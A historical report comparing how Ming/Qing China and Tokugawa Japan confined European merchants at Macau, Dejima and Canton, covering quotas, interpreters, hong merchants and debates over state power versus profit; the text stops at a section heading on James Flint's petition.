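# Confining Foreign Merchants to Enclaves: Dejima, the Canton System and Portuguese Macau

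## Three enclaves and the problem they were meant to solve

From the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, the rulers of China and Japan let European merchants trade on their coasts but kept nearly all of them inside a few small enclaves, where foreigners could live and do business under the host state's rules. The Portuguese had one at Macau, a peninsula in the Pearl River Delta in southern China. The Dutch had one on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. At Canton (now Guangzhou), upriver from Macau, the British, French, Dutch, Swedes, Danes and later the Americans rented a strip of buildings between the city wall and the river. In this report, "confinement" means all the rules that kept these merchants in one place and restricted them to trade.

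The Ming dynasty ruled China until 1644, followed by the Qing, a dynasty of Manchus from the northeast. The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government based in Edo (now Tokyo), ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 and presided over regional lords called daimyo, who kept their own lands and soldiers. For most of this time no European force in Asian waters could have dictated terms to either country. Fordham (2024), in *Linguists, state, and commerce in the Pearl River Delta, 1500–1700*, draws on recent work that attributes European success in Asia partly to the newcomers' willingness to submit to stronger Asian empires. Merchants who could not profit on those terms could leave, as the English left Japan in 1623.

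### What each side wanted and feared

Europeans mostly wanted Chinese goods. Fordham lists silk, porcelain from the inland kilns of Jingdezhen, sugar, lacquerware, rhubarb and a root that supposedly cured syphilis; tea became the main export later. The English paid for these goods chiefly in silver, with some woollen cloth. Japan had its own silver and a large demand for Chinese silk, but official trade between the two countries stopped in 1557, according to Arano in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*. When the Ming court let its subjects sail to Southeast Asia again in 1567, it still forbade them to go to Japan. A carrier who could call at both countries could make large profits without bringing anything from Europe. The Portuguese at Macau did so first, and the Dutch followed. Van Dyke (2023), in *Leanqua and Anqua*, describes a 1689 contract in which the Dutch promised the governor-general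 at Canton 4,000 piculs of Japanese copper (a picul was about 60 kilograms) in return for silk and other goods. A ship returning from Japan was to leave the copper at the islands near Macau.

The hosts also benefited from the trade. Ming officials were converting taxes from labour service into silver, and foreign trade brought the silver in. Under the Qing, the duties from Canton went straight to the imperial household, as MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Canton Trade* explains. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who dominated Japan before the Tokugawa, valued the Portuguese partly for their firearms. The shogunate later wanted silk, sugar, medicines and news. Every Dutch ship had to submit a report on events abroad, which interpreters translated and sent to Edo. According to the National Diet Library's *Dutch Factory on Deshima*, the reports were originally meant to keep watch on enemies of the Dutch,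 such as Portugal, and to stop missionaries from entering secretly.

Japan's rulers feared missionaries most. The Portuguese reached Japan in 1543, and by 1585 they had fortified Nagasaki and controlled it, as the historian Conrad Totman recounts in an essay for the Association for Asian Studies. Their priests courted daimyo, who could press their followers to convert. Hideyoshi seized the town in 1587 and moved against the priests while trying to keep the merchants. The Tokugawa shoguns inherited this fear and also worried about the defeated rivals they ruled, since any daimyo who dealt directly with foreign traders would have money, guns and perhaps an ally. *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis 2012) reprints in translation the 1639 order that shut out the Portuguese. The order accuses them of smuggling in priests and sending supplies to believers in hiding, and it threatens punishment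 for believers who band together to do harm, but it contains no objection to trade. Vaporis adds that the shogunate waited to expel the Portuguese until the Dutch had given assurances that they could make up the lost volume.

In China the problem began with piracy. Early Ming rulers had banned private seafaring, and smugglers took over the trade. A Portuguese embassy of 1517 ended in violence, and officials then treated the Portuguese as another band of coastal criminals and barred them from the delta. By the middle of the century many officials had concluded that the ban was driving men to violence, and that legal trade would reduce it and raise revenue.

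Two centuries later Qing officials worried less about raids than about collusion. In 1760 the governor-general at Canton, Li Shiyao, won the emperor's approval for five regulations on foreigners. *The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* (Grant 2012) reproduces them in full. Only the fifth is mainly about violent foreign sailors. The first forbids foreign merchants to spend the winter in the city, where Li feared they would plot with Chinese merchants. The next three deal with Chinese who might borrow foreign capital, carry foreigners' letters inland, work as their servants or slip in and out of their lodgings. The modern translation repeatedly uses the words "intrigue" and "traitors". Li was writing soon after an English attempt to open a second port, when officials were alarmed. Still, his worry resembled the shogunate's, that foreign merchants might become unmanageable if they had friends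 inside the country.

### Macau, Dejima and Canton

Macau was the first of the three enclaves. Portuguese private traders, working illegally along the coast, used to put up huts on offshore islands each season and destroy them when they sailed. *Macao*, a short history of the port by the CAPASIA research project, dates permanent settlement to 1557. Some historians think the traders got permission by bribing local officials, and others think the Ming granted it as a reward for military help. By the early 1570s, the Portuguese had a recognised right to stay in return for ground rent.

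Dejima was built between 1634 and 1636, on the shogun's order and at the expense of Nagasaki's merchants, to separate the Portuguese from the townspeople. In 1635 the shogunate also forbade Japanese to go abroad, on pain of death. A rebellion broke out at Shimabara, near Nagasaki, in 1637–38, and the shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639. The Spanish had already gone in 1624, which left the Dutch. They were Protestants who promised not to preach, and they traded from Hirado, another port in the same region. In 1640 officials ordered them to demolish their buildings there, on the pretext that a warehouse was marked with a Christian-era date, and in 1641 moved them to the empty island of Dejima. They stayed until American and European treaties of the 1850s changed the terms of all foreign trade.

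Canton took longer to become an enclave. The Qing banned sea trade while they fought a rival regime on Taiwan, and in 1684, after it surrendered, they opened ports in four provinces to foreign ships, according to CAPASIA's *Visualizing Ports for Imperial Oversight*. Captains tried several harbours, and according to Van Dyke, most came to prefer Canton because its officials kept Chinese merchants competing with one another and kept the court's outside favourites at a distance. In 1736 the Qianlong emperor dropped a 10 per cent surtax there, and from then on every foreign ship went to Canton except an occasional Spanish one from Manila. When the English tried to open another port in the 1750s, the emperor responded in 1757 by making Canton the only one, which turned twenty years of practice into law. The Portuguese kept Macau, and the Spanish kept a right to trade at Amoy (Xiamen). Historians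 call these arrangements the "Canton system", which lasted until Britain won the First Opium War in 1842.

### The measures they shared

Daily life differed a good deal among the three places, but officials in all of them used much the same methods. The entries below come from CAPASIA and Fordham for Macau, the National Diet Library and Vaporis for Dejima, and Grant for Canton and for the rule on Macau's letters.

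| Measure | Macau | Dejima | Canton |
|---|---|---|---|
| One port | The Portuguese paid rent and duties to China there | Nagasaki only, from 1641 | Canton only, from 1757 |
| Watched residence | A peninsula, with Chinese officials near the town wall | An island with a single bridge | Lodgings under the eye of licensed merchants; no wintering in the city |
| Licensed go-betweens | Bilingual interpreters who answered to both governments | Hereditary families of interpreters | Licensed merchants, interpreters and suppliers |
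| Limits on contact | Letters to the court in Beijing went through Chinese officials | The Dutch could not leave freely, and few Japanese could visit | No hired letter-carriers; almost no Chinese servants |
| Threat behind the rules | Chinese control of the town's supplies | Expulsion, with death for any Portuguese who came back | Loss of access to the market |

Much of the burden of these controls fell on the hosts' own subjects. Under Li's regulations, Chinese who borrowed from foreigners or carried letters for them faced punishment, as did negligent magistrates. Fordham finds that officials used the same method a century earlier, managing foreigners indirectly through violence, or the threat of it, against interpreters. Language was part of the same problem, since a merchant who could read and write Chinese had less need of an interpreter who reported on him. The Royal Asiatic Society's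 *Chinese Documents on Trade Regulations with the English* records that the English were still having to ask Qing officials about learning to speak and write Chinese early in the nineteenth century.

The threat to stop trade could hurt the side that made it. In 1740 the Dutch massacred about 10,000 ethnic Chinese at Batavia (now Jakarta), their headquarters in Asia. Grant reports that officials in Beijing seriously considered closing or restricting foreign trade in response, but the Qianlong emperor decided against it in 1742.

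### Officials, go-betweens and companies

In Japan, the shogun's senior councillors sent orders to the magistrates of Nagasaki, who governed the port for the shogunate. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) ran the trading post across the bridge on Dejima, under a chief whom the Japanese called *kapitan*. After the company was dissolved in 1799, the Dutch government ran the post.

At Canton, authority was divided among more officials. The governor-general, whom Europeans called the viceroy, commanded the troops of two provinces, while a governor handled the civil affairs of one of them, Guangdong. An imperial superintendent, whom Europeans called the Hoppo, ran customs. After 1750 every Hoppo came from the emperor's household department. He could write to the emperor directly, and Grant notes that this put him roughly on a level with the governor-general.

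After the 1750s, foreigners rarely dealt with any of these men in person. They dealt instead with hong merchants, Chinese traders licensed by the state to do business with Europeans. One hong merchant served as security merchant for each arriving ship and was answerable for its duties and its crew's behaviour. A linguist interpreted, handled the paperwork and reported to officials. A comprador supplied food and hired servants.

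The largest foreign customer was the English East India Company (EIC), which held the monopoly of British trade with China until 1834. Like its Dutch rival, it had a charter from its home state and acted abroad partly as a business and partly as a government. Macau had no such company. Its private merchants ran the town through a council, the Senate, nominally under a Portuguese viceroy at Goa in India. Canton also had private traders, who dealt on their own account and outside any company's control.

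### Were China and Japan "closed"?

Historians long described China and Japan as closed. John King Fairbank gave the most influential version of this view for China in *Trade and Diplomacy on the China Coast* (1953). He described a court that fitted foreigners into a tribute system and suffered, in a phrase that Fordham quotes, from "intellectual complacency about the barbarian world". In this view, the Canton system was corrupt and inefficient, and its repeated breakdowns led to the Opium War.

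But the trade grew almost without a break for nearly a century and a half, and Paul Van Dyke, Weng Eang Cheong and Susan Schopp built a different account around that fact. Cheong complained that historians were reading nineteenth-century grievances back into earlier and better times. Van Dyke argued that they had relied too much on Chinese official papers, which set out how the trade should run, and had neglected European records in languages other than English. He turned to the journals and registers of people who did the trading. In *Whampoa and the Canton Trade*, Van Dyke (2020) also finds that foreigners around the port were treated much more accommodatingly than earlier research had suggested. Van Dyke and Schopp (2018), in *The Private Side of the Canton Trade, 1700–1840*, quote a contemporary, William Milburn, who wrote in 1813 that nowhere else could a foreign merchant do business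 with "so much ease and dispatch". The Qianlong emperor made a similar claim to George III, in the letter reproduced as the USC US-China Institute's *Edict I from the Qianlong Emperor*: the British had enjoyed "full liberty to trade at Canton for many a year". He was hardly a neutral witness, since he was turning down a British request in the same letter.

The growth seems undisputed, but it shows only that merchants could prosper under the restrictions, not that the restrictions were light.

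Foreigners constantly complained about them, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures, and Van Dyke himself gives evidence of force. In 1727 English traders who wanted to avoid the surtax asked Suqua, a leading Canton merchant, to meet them at Amoy. He refused because he feared officials at Canton would seize his houses and goods.

The Japanese label, *sakoku* or "closed country", first appeared in 1801, according to the Nippon Foundation, when the Nagasaki interpreter Shizuki Tadao translated part of a book by Engelbert Kaempfer, a German physician who had lived on Dejima. The edicts of the 1630s had no title. Ronald Toby argued in the 1980s that Japan had remained part of East Asian diplomacy, and Arano replaced the idea of a closed country with that of "four portals". The Dutch and Chinese traded at Nagasaki, while three daimyo handled relations with Korea, the kingdom of Ryukyu (now Okinawa)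 and the Ainu people of the north.

Even on this revised view, Japan's foreign trade did not boom as Canton's did. Vaporis writes that trade with Korea and China rose after the Portuguese left, but that foreign trade fell in the early eighteenth century as officials worried about the drain of silver and copper. Totman judges, in the Association for Asian Studies essay, that trade survived without really prospering. Rising profits, which might explain why everyone put up with confinement at Canton, cannot easily explain why the Dutch stayed on Dejima for more than two centuries.

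Historians who give up the idea of closed countries still have to explain what kept the merchants confined. It may have been state power, since officials could starve, expel or kill anyone who broke the rules. It may have been shared profit, which gave foreigners and their Chinese or Japanese partners a reason to police themselves. Or the two sides may have kept renegotiating the rules, each giving way on some points to keep what it cared about most. Historians also disagree about whether smuggling, debt and private traders had already ruined confinement from inside, or whether it was still working when foreign warships ended it.

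## Dejima and the view that state power kept merchants in place

Nagasaki provides the best evidence that state power kept foreign merchants in place. The shogunate governed the port directly and had soldiers nearby. The Dutch had a dozen or so men on an island, and officials could cut off their supplies by closing a bridge. If the shogunate could end Dutch trade whenever it liked, and the Dutch knew it, the Dutch had good reason to do nothing except trade.

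The Dutch had learned this before they moved to Dejima. In 1627 the Company sent an envoy, Pieter Nuijts, but the shogunate refused to recognise the governor-general at Batavia as a ruler who could deal with other rulers. Laver's essay on Dutch gifts, *Most Exquisite Curiosities of Nature and Art*, recounts that Nuijts later spent several years as a prisoner in Japan over a quarrel with Japanese merchants on Taiwan, and that Dutch trade stopped. The shogun Iemitsu released him in 1636, delighted by a copper chandelier that the Dutch had given for the memorial to Iemitsu's grandfather. During the Shimabara rebellion the Dutch bombarded the rebels from the sea at the shogunate's request, according to Gilbert (2006) in *Paper Trails*. The National Diet Library notes that when the Dutch were ordered to pull down the buildings at Hirado in 1640, their chief, François Caron, obeyed without resistance.

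In *The Company and the Shogun*, the historian Adam Clulow argues that the Dutch backed down in each of these clashes and gave up some claim to act as a sovereign power. In his account, they went from subjects of a fictional king to loyal vassals of the shogun, from pirates to meek merchants, and from defenders of their own rights over colonial territory to people subject to the shogun's law.

The Company had warships, and in the 1630s it used them against Portuguese ships sailing between Nagasaki and Macau. But Japan banned its people from going abroad, which left the Company few Japanese ships to seize and so little to threaten Japan with at sea. It could also be beaten at sea. The Zheng family, who ran a Chinese trading and military organisation, drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2018), Clulow cites recent work showing that the Zheng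 could challenge the Company in every part of its Asian strategy.

### An island with a guarded bridge

Dejima covered about 15,000 square metres, or roughly two football pitches. The National Diet Library counts some sixty structures and a vegetable garden. Ten to fifteen Dutchmen lived there, including the chief, his deputy, a secretary, a physician, carpenters and cooks, with servants they brought from Java. The Company paid rent for the island. Some residents stayed much longer than their chiefs. In *The Nagasaki Trade of the Tokugawa Era*, Cullen (2017) suggests that slaves brought by individual Dutchmen may have spent the rest of their lives there, which would explain why they spoke good Japanese.

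Guards watched the bridge day and night. Laver writes that the only Japanese who could cross, apart from officials and merchants, were prostitutes. The Dutch could not hold Christian services, walk into the city or trade with its people. *The Factory and the People of Nagasaki* (2014) stresses that any contact beyond the island had to go through Japanese officials.

Most of that contact went through the interpreters. At least thirty families passed the work down from generation to generation and ranked their members as senior or junior. Each year one senior and one junior "reporting interpreter" took charge of official messages between the Dutch and the magistrates and oversaw the trade. The interpreters belonged to the city's administration, so a Dutch chief who wanted to complain about them usually had to do so through them.

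The shogunate also limited how long each Dutch chief could stay. *A tale of one city* (Knoest, 2023), a study of Nagasaki drawn largely from the chiefs' diaries, explains that the aim was to stop them from forming ties with daimyo. A chief had to leave after a year and could return only after at least a year away, three times at most. The shogunate was similarly suspicious of its own men, and made the Nagasaki magistrates alternate each year between the port and Edo.

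### One ship's season

A Dutch ship usually arrived from Batavia in late summer and anchored off the Papenberg, an islet near the harbour mouth. Officials searched it, removed its arms and sails, and sealed up any Christian books until the ship left. Boats then towed it to its anchorage in the harbour. The new chief came ashore with the Company's letters, and the Dutch held a council on Dejima to read them. Interpreters sent a copy of the cargo invoice to Edo, which would have made it difficult for a chief to hide part of the cargo.

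Labourers then unloaded the goods, mostly silk in the seventeenth century and increasingly sugar in the eighteenth. Until 1655 a guild of Japanese merchants had to buy all the imported raw silk that remained after the shogunate and certain daimyo had taken a fixed share, according to CAPASIA's *The Chinese in Nagasaki and Japanese Systems of Trade Control*. From 1698 a government clearing house bought the whole cargo and passed it on to merchants. In a diary that Cullen quotes, a Dutch chief complained in 1717 that he had to sell his goods before the merchants inspected them.

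In return the Dutch took silver until the shogunate stopped them in 1668, then gold and more and more copper, packed in chests of about a picul each. Some chests also served as ballast. The two sides compared accounts, and the ship had to sail by a date the shogunate had fixed. The outgoing chief sailed with it, and his successor stayed with the staff and prepared for the journey to Edo.

### The journey to Edo

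The chief had to go to the shogun's court every year, and later every four years, to give thanks for permission to trade. The Dutch made the journey 166 times. OAG Notizen (2025) describes the journey that began on 22 December 1655, when the new chief, Joan Boucheljon, left Nagasaki with four other Company employees and a large Japanese escort.

Laver writes that as soon as the party reached Edo, early in February, it had its list of presents translated and sent to Inoue Masashige, the official who supervised the Dutch. Inoue inspected the rarities, advised on which ones suited the shogun and said whether to give more or less. Other officials came to look and to drink the Company's wine. The Dutch bathed in the Japanese manner the night before their audience on 10 February, where the shogun sat on a dais, dressed in black. After the audience, they went from house to house leaving gifts for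 senior officials, received thirty silk robes from the shogun in return, and waited until the first week of March for permission to go home. By the later seventeenth century, the Dutch got only a glimpse of the shogun at such audiences before attendants hurried them out.

One offended official could do the Dutch a great deal of harm. In 1665 they gave the shogun two candelabra that a powerful councillor, Inaba Masanori, had wanted for himself. The shogun liked them, but the Dutch spent several years trying to placate Inaba. The physician Kaempfer wrote that Inaba waited for his chance and then punished the Dutch severely. Kaempfer arrived 25 years later, so he was repeating what the Dutch believed, but their belief is some evidence of how exposed they felt.

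The journey also gave the Dutch a yearly chance to win favor at court, often at little expense. A chief merchant noted in 1647 that goodwill cost the Company only some spectacles, telescopes, butter, wine, almonds and cheese.

### The walled compound for the Chinese

The shogunate also confined Chinese traders, which suggests that Dejima was not only a defence against European priests and guns. The Chinese had traded at Nagasaki from the port's beginnings, and many had married and settled there. According to CAPASIA, the shogunate restricted Chinese ships to Nagasaki in 1635, and after 1636 it barred Chinese traders from marrying Japanese women or living among the townspeople. Visiting crews still lodged in the city, first at inns whose owners acted as brokers and from 1666 in neighbourhoods that took turns as hosts.

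After the Qing lifted their ban on sea trade in 1684, more Chinese ships arrived than the city could absorb. Suzuki's table shows 27 ships entering in 1683. By 1688 so many had come that 77 had to leave without trading. The authorities cut the number to seventy a year, and in 1689 they moved the Chinese into a walled compound of 229 by 133 metres with four watchtowers. It had about twice the area of Dejima, but Cullen reports that more than two thousand people lived there each year in dirty and difficult conditions, which works out at about fifteen square metres per person.

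Officials could be rougher with the Chinese than with the Dutch. They sometimes made the Chinese strip before boarding, and closed nearby streets while ships were loading. According to Nagasaki City, Chinese captains would pretend to have a broken mast or rudder in order to linger offshore and smuggle, so patrol boats took them water and vegetables and urged them into port. From 1715, Chinese ships could not trade without a Japanese permit.

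The compound supports the state-power view in one respect: the shogunate was able to confine thousands of people who had been living fairly freely. But the Chinese were independent traders with no company or home government to speak for them, whereas the Dutch traded as a single firm that could decide to stop coming.

### Falling quotas, and why the Dutch stayed

The shogunate also used its power to shrink the trade. It had little objection to imports, but Japan was running out of metal to pay for them. Arai Hakuseki, an adviser to two shoguns, calculated that the country's precious metals would run out in 107 years at the current rate of loss. Officials therefore capped the annual value of Dutch trade, measured in taels (a unit of silver weighing about 37 grams), and the amount of copper the Dutch could export. The figures below come from Knoest, except for those in the last row, which are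 converted from Cullen's.

| From | Ceiling in taels | Copper in piculs | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1685 | 300,000 | A quota | 260,000 for the Company and 40,000 for its staff's private trade |
| 1715 | 300,000 | 15,000 | Two ships a year |
| 1720 | 300,000 | 10,000 | |
| 1733 | 240,000 | 10,000 | A premium of 6,000 taels from 1738 |
| 1744 | 120,000 | 5,000 | One or two ships; half the usual gifts |
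| 1752–53 | 250,000 | 11,000 | The premium becomes permanent |
| 1791 | 70,000 | Reduced | One ship a year |

Cullen warns against reading these ceilings too literally. They were first meant to stop silver leaving the country. Once silver exports had almost ceased, they became rough guides for managing the trade, which could exceed them if payment took another form. But the trend was clearly downward, and no Dutch protest ever got the ceiling back to 300,000 taels.

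The Company's directors in the Netherlands questioned why the Dutch stayed at Dejima, and said they would rather close the post if it could not pay its way. Its account books showed poor results, but Knoest summarises work by Kees Camfferman and Terence Cook, who found that the books made the post look less profitable than it was. The clerks entered Japanese copper at cost, so any gain from selling it in India appeared only later and elsewhere. They did not properly adjust their exchange rate when the shogunate debased its coinage. The Company also had no clear rule for dividing shipping, interest and the risk of loss at sea among its Asian posts. With these faults corrected, profits still fell, but by much less, and Camfferman and Cook think that keeping the post open made economic sense.

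Officials at Batavia knew at the time that they needed copper to keep their trade within Asia going, and that they could not yet do without Japan's, whatever Dejima itself earned. A posting to the island could also pay very well, because the men there could trade in certain goods on their own account, and some smuggled too.

This qualifies the view that state power kept the merchants in place. The shogunate could set harsh terms because it could expel the Dutch, but it could not force them to come, so those terms held only as long as Japanese copper was worth the voyage.

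### Bargaining behind the rules

Knoest's main objection to the view that the shogunate was all-powerful concerns what happened between Edo's orders and the trade on Dejima. He borrows three ideas from Luke Roberts, a historian of Tokugawa politics. *Omote* was the formal, public side of a relationship, in which an inferior had to show obedience. *Uchi* was the inner space where the inferior ran his own affairs. *Naishō* were informal agreements about how far practice could depart from the formal rules. Daimyo followed such agreements, which grew out of precedent. It was normal to work around a formal rule quietly, though challenging it openly was dangerous.

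The Dutch had an early lesson in this while still at Hirado. After Portuguese complaints of piracy, the shogunate ordered Dutch ships to wait twenty days after the last Portuguese ship had left before sailing. A Nagasaki official, Suetsugu Heizō, persuaded the magistrate to shorten the wait to fifteen days, but the Dutch had meanwhile petitioned Edo for the same five-day reduction. Heizō told them that their ships could have left early if they had not involved Edo, and that now everyone had to wait for a reply.

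In the 1740s the Dutch tried tougher tactics. The Company had contracted to bring a million pounds of sugar and 400,000 pounds of sappanwood, a dyewood, in return for copper, but it could not deliver after the massacre of Chinese at Batavia disrupted sugar-making there. In 1741 the chief, Jacob van der Waeijen, nevertheless refused to unload until the interpreters signed a promise of better prices and more copper. When the interpreters later offered only 4,000 taels of the usual 6,000-tael premium, he threatened to reload and leave. He also refused their offer to find the other 2,000 elsewhere, because that would have made 4,000 the new standard. He eventually got the full 6,000, and the interpreters told him that they were covering the difference in prices with their own money.

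Local officials invented orders from the shogun. In January 1743 they told Van der Waeijen that Edo would halve the trade, and on the 18th he protested in writing that Batavia might close the post. On 4 February they read him another letter from Edo, under which the Dutch were free to leave Japan for good but could not raise the subject of trade at court the next year. It seemed to answer his protest, but only seventeen days had passed, and a letter took at least twenty to reach Edo. The real order, dated the previous November, is in a later Japanese collection of documents. It halves the trade but has none of the additions that made him suspicious. Knoest thinks Van der Waeijen was probably right that someone in Nagasaki had added them.

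The Dutch sometimes gained from such contests. In 1744 the interpreters told them to accept 5,000 chests of copper or leave. They prepared to leave, and the magistrate found another 1,000 chests "on private account". The next year Van der Waeijen asked the magistrate to sign and stamp a translation of another supposed shogunal order. The magistrate refused, and the standoff lasted weeks. According to the diary, the lord of Hizen, a neighbouring daimyo, secretly let Van der Waeijen know that he had told the magistrate not to let the Dutch leave. The Dutch finally got 10,000 piculs, 1,000 more than they had been offered.

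These threats worked partly because Nagasaki needed the Dutch. Cullen calls the city a company town, in which officials and their dependants made up about a third of the population. Poverty was widespread in years when a Dutch ship failed to arrive. The population fell by half between 1696 and 1789.

The Japanese then took up the same methods. In 1747 the magistrate would not let the new chief land until the Dutch accepted his terms, and when he relented, he allowed each man a chest of clothes, bedding and one slave. The worst clash came in 1751. The chief, Abraham van Suchtelen, had been pressing for more copper and higher prices at Nagasaki and at Edo, and he refused to promise that the Dutch would stop asking. The magistrate put nearly all the interpreters under house arrest, kept cooks and water-carriers off the island, cut the water supply to the kitchen and sent armed retainers to patrol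 day and night. After several days he gave the Dutch five more days to pack up and leave, and they began to pack. On 15 September officials told them they could trade on the previous year's terms.

The Dutch came out at least even on prices and copper, an apparent failure of state power, but the shogunate did enforce the date it had fixed for the ships to sail. When Van Suchtelen stayed past that date in November to argue over unpaid debts, the magistrate ordered him to board that same night or be carried aboard, and he went. The Dutch could hold out for weeks over the terms of trade, which had always been negotiable, but gave way within hours when a formal rule was backed by force.

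Relations improved from 1752. The new magistrate let the Dutch take a pleasure cruise in the bay and visit villages and temples, although a shogunal decree forbade them to leave the island. He also offered copper to individual Dutchmen, reasoning that Edo's quota applied only to the Company. In 1758, after a ship sank on its way to Japan, the chief, Herbert Vermeulen, asked the interpreters for advice and mostly took it. He obtained the full 11,000 chests of copper, partly on credit, with 4,000 to remain on Dejima. Collecting the copper and paying for it would take three ships the next year, one more than the rules allowed. The Dutch suggested that officials count the third ship toward the previous year, and the magistrate agreed.

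Nearly all of this comes from diaries that the Dutch chiefs wrote knowing their superiors would read them, and Van der Waeijen in particular portrays himself very favorably. Knoest suspects that another chief, Hendrik van Homoed, recorded a refusal of the private copper mainly for his superiors in Batavia to read. The Japanese side of these talks was mostly oral and probably left no papers. The broad pattern still seems reliable because contracts and copper deliveries support it, but the accounts of laughing interpreters and secret messages deserve more caution. The diaries are clear enough to correct the National Diet Library's statement that the Japanese government set prices unilaterally. The government made the opening offer, and the two sides could then argue into the small hours for days.

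### Smuggling and its limits

Smuggling poses a different problem for the state-power view, since nobody in authority had agreed to it. The most alarming cases involved weapons. In 1667 the Nagasaki magistrate's office broke up a ring of 87 people who had been shipping arms to Korea, the largest documented smuggling crackdown of the Tokugawa period, according to Kang (2023), in *How Network Analysis Uncovers International Networks of Smuggling History*. Another famous arms case, in 1676, involved trade with China. Knoest (2013), in *'The Japanese connection'*, finds that many kinds of people took part in such networks and challenged the merchants who held a state monopoly.

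Cullen thinks historians have exaggerated how common smuggling was. Japan had no high import duties to evade, unlike much of Europe, and smugglers had no distribution network of their own, so they needed established merchants who could be caught. Much of the smuggling at Nagasaki consisted of poor Chinese sailors trying to hide tiny amounts of silver. The city's criminal records show fewer than three cases a year on average between 1718 and 1862, but 53 in little more than a year in 1825–26, when officials mounted a campaign against smuggling. The number of recorded cases must depend heavily on how hard officials were looking, so the low average is weak evidence that little smuggling took place, and Cullen's argument about duties and distribution seems stronger.

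Information leaked as well. The magistrates did not want the Dutch to know what the Chinese were buying and selling, and in 1727 they threatened corporal punishment for anyone who told them. By 1732 the Dutch were getting the figures again. Cullen suggests this was because many interpreters were short of money and had borrowed from the Dutch.

The largest gap in enforcement came from a Japanese lord rather than from foreigners. The daimyo of Satsuma, in the far south, brought in Chinese goods through Ryukyu. The shogunate set limits on that trade, but Satsuma never observed them, and Cullen judges that the shogunate could not enforce them for political reasons. A great lord with an army was harder to control than a dozen Dutchmen on an island. The strongest argument relies on a united state, but the state was less united elsewhere than at Nagasaki, which the shogunate ruled directly.

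### Whether the bending weakened the regime

There is a fair case that breaches and exceptions weakened the shogunate's control. Copper above the quota defeated the quota's purpose, and in 1744 the excess came to a fifth of the official amount. Exceptions also became rights. The 6,000-tael premium began as a favour in 1738 and became permanent in the contract of 1752–53. Magistrates who forged the shogun's orders undermined the authority they were supposed to represent. If the lord of Hizen did send secret messages to Dejima, confinement there failed at least once to prevent the kind of contact the shogunate most feared.

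The argument that bending the rules let the regime last seems stronger, though. Most of the concessions concerned prices, quantities and small comforts, and none gave the Dutch a church, a second port or an alliance with a daimyo. They were also small compared with the cuts. The Dutch won back hundreds or a few thousand piculs of copper after the shogunate had already taken away much of their trade. If Nagasaki had enforced every order strictly, the directors might well have carried out their threat to close the post. In the propositions that accompany his thesis, Knoest argues that the shogunate granted Nagasaki some discretion and intervened drastically only when events threatened the stability of Tokugawa society. He adds that it may even have allowed for some copper leaving above the quota, but says this is uncertain.

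Clulow's and Knoest's findings conflict less than they first appear to. If the Dutch had become the shogun's vassals, as Clulow argues, then like other vassals they had room to bargain as long as they kept up the show of obedience. Dutch chiefs who took trade complaints to the senior councillors in Edo usually got nothing and infuriated Nagasaki, while Vermeulen, who behaved impeccably at court, got his copper.

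Fear kept this arrangement in place, and Japanese officials had at least as much to fear as the Dutch. During the standoff of 1745, servants on the island told Van der Waeijen that if he sailed without trading, the magistrate and the interpreters would have to kill themselves to spare their families disgrace. The Company would have gone a year without copper and perhaps lost the post.

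## Canton and the view that profit and liability kept merchants in place

People at Canton also had plenty to fear, but historians of the port usually attribute the system's long life to profit and liability. Almost everyone involved in the trade made money from it, from the emperor's household to the customs clerks, so few wanted to disturb it. When a foreigner broke the rules, officials usually punished a Chinese merchant or interpreter who had guaranteed his conduct, which gave guarantors good reason to keep foreigners in order. Van Dyke has done most to show how well the trade ran. Grant, who trained as a lawyer, explains how the liability worked, often drawing on Weng Eang Cheong's study of the hong merchants.

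### Trial and error, 1685–1757

The Canton system grew out of trading by officials. Before the Qing opened the coast in 1684, Shang Kexi, the prince who held Guangdong for the new dynasty, licensed merchants to deal with foreigners and collect customs taxes. Grant cites a contemporary estimate of Shang's fortune at a million taels. The court abolished the southern princedoms in 1681, and the merchants found other patrons. Foreigners knew them by names such as the "Viceroy's Merchant".

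In this period, a merchant's position could collapse when his patron left office. The governor-general Wu Xingzuo sent junks and envoys to the Dutch at Batavia, but the missions stopped when a successor took over at the end of 1689. Early the next year, one of Wu's agents wrote to the Dutch that their trade at Canton had worsened. Officials at Canton also had to fend off merchants from distant provinces who had bought trading privileges from the emperor or one of his sons.

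Van Dyke follows these early years through two partners from Fujian, Leanqua and Anqua, who traded with Europeans at Canton and sent their own junks to Southeast Asia. In 1702 the English contracted with them and with eight other merchants. This competition raised the prices Europeans got for their imports and lowered what they paid for Chinese goods. Officials were already accommodating about business, but they would not give Europeans access to the interior. The two Hoppos then in office even declined the presents the French had brought, saying that the French had come a long way and waited long enough for their goods. But when the partners took the French to ask the governor-general, Shi Lin, for permission to visit the silk and porcelain districts inland, he read the request twice, put it in his pocket and never mentioned it again.

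According to Van Dyke, the trade had gone from corrupt and uncertain to stable by the 1720s. Some corruption remained, but too little to hinder growth. His account of the two partners relies entirely on foreign records, because he searched Chinese records for years and found no mention of either man. It may therefore give too much weight to what pleased European customers.

Foreign records mention security merchants in the 1720s, and the practice may have come from Macau. By about 1735 every foreign ship at Canton had to have one. Cheong, quoted by Grant, observes that the Hoppo wanted more control over foreigners but, "perhaps unintentionally", had to strengthen the merchants to get it. In 1745 the Qianlong emperor approved the arrangement on the advice of Ce Leng, who was both governor-general and Hoppo. The emperor told officials to choose only wealthy and respectable men, because they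 would guarantee his revenue. Grant suspects that the recent massacre at Batavia had also made the court more anxious about security.

Three edicts of May 1755 turned custom into a monopoly by giving thirteen merchants the exclusive right to trade with Europeans. The six most senior could also stand security for ships. Shopkeepers who wanted to deal with foreigners had to register in groups of five, with each man liable for the others' foreign debts, though it is unclear whether anyone ever enforced this.

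By the time a hong merchant guaranteed his first ship, he had a good deal at stake that the state could take away. Joining the hong merchants usually cost between 30,000 and 80,000 Spanish dollars, each worth about 0.72 of a tael, and the governor-general, the governor, the Hoppo and their assistants shared the money. More than half the heads of hong firms also bought an official title. The "qua" at the end of their trading names came from the Chinese word for an official, and from it foreigners knew they were dealing with a licensed merchant. A merchant who lost his title suffered serious disgrace in Canton.

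### James Flint's petition

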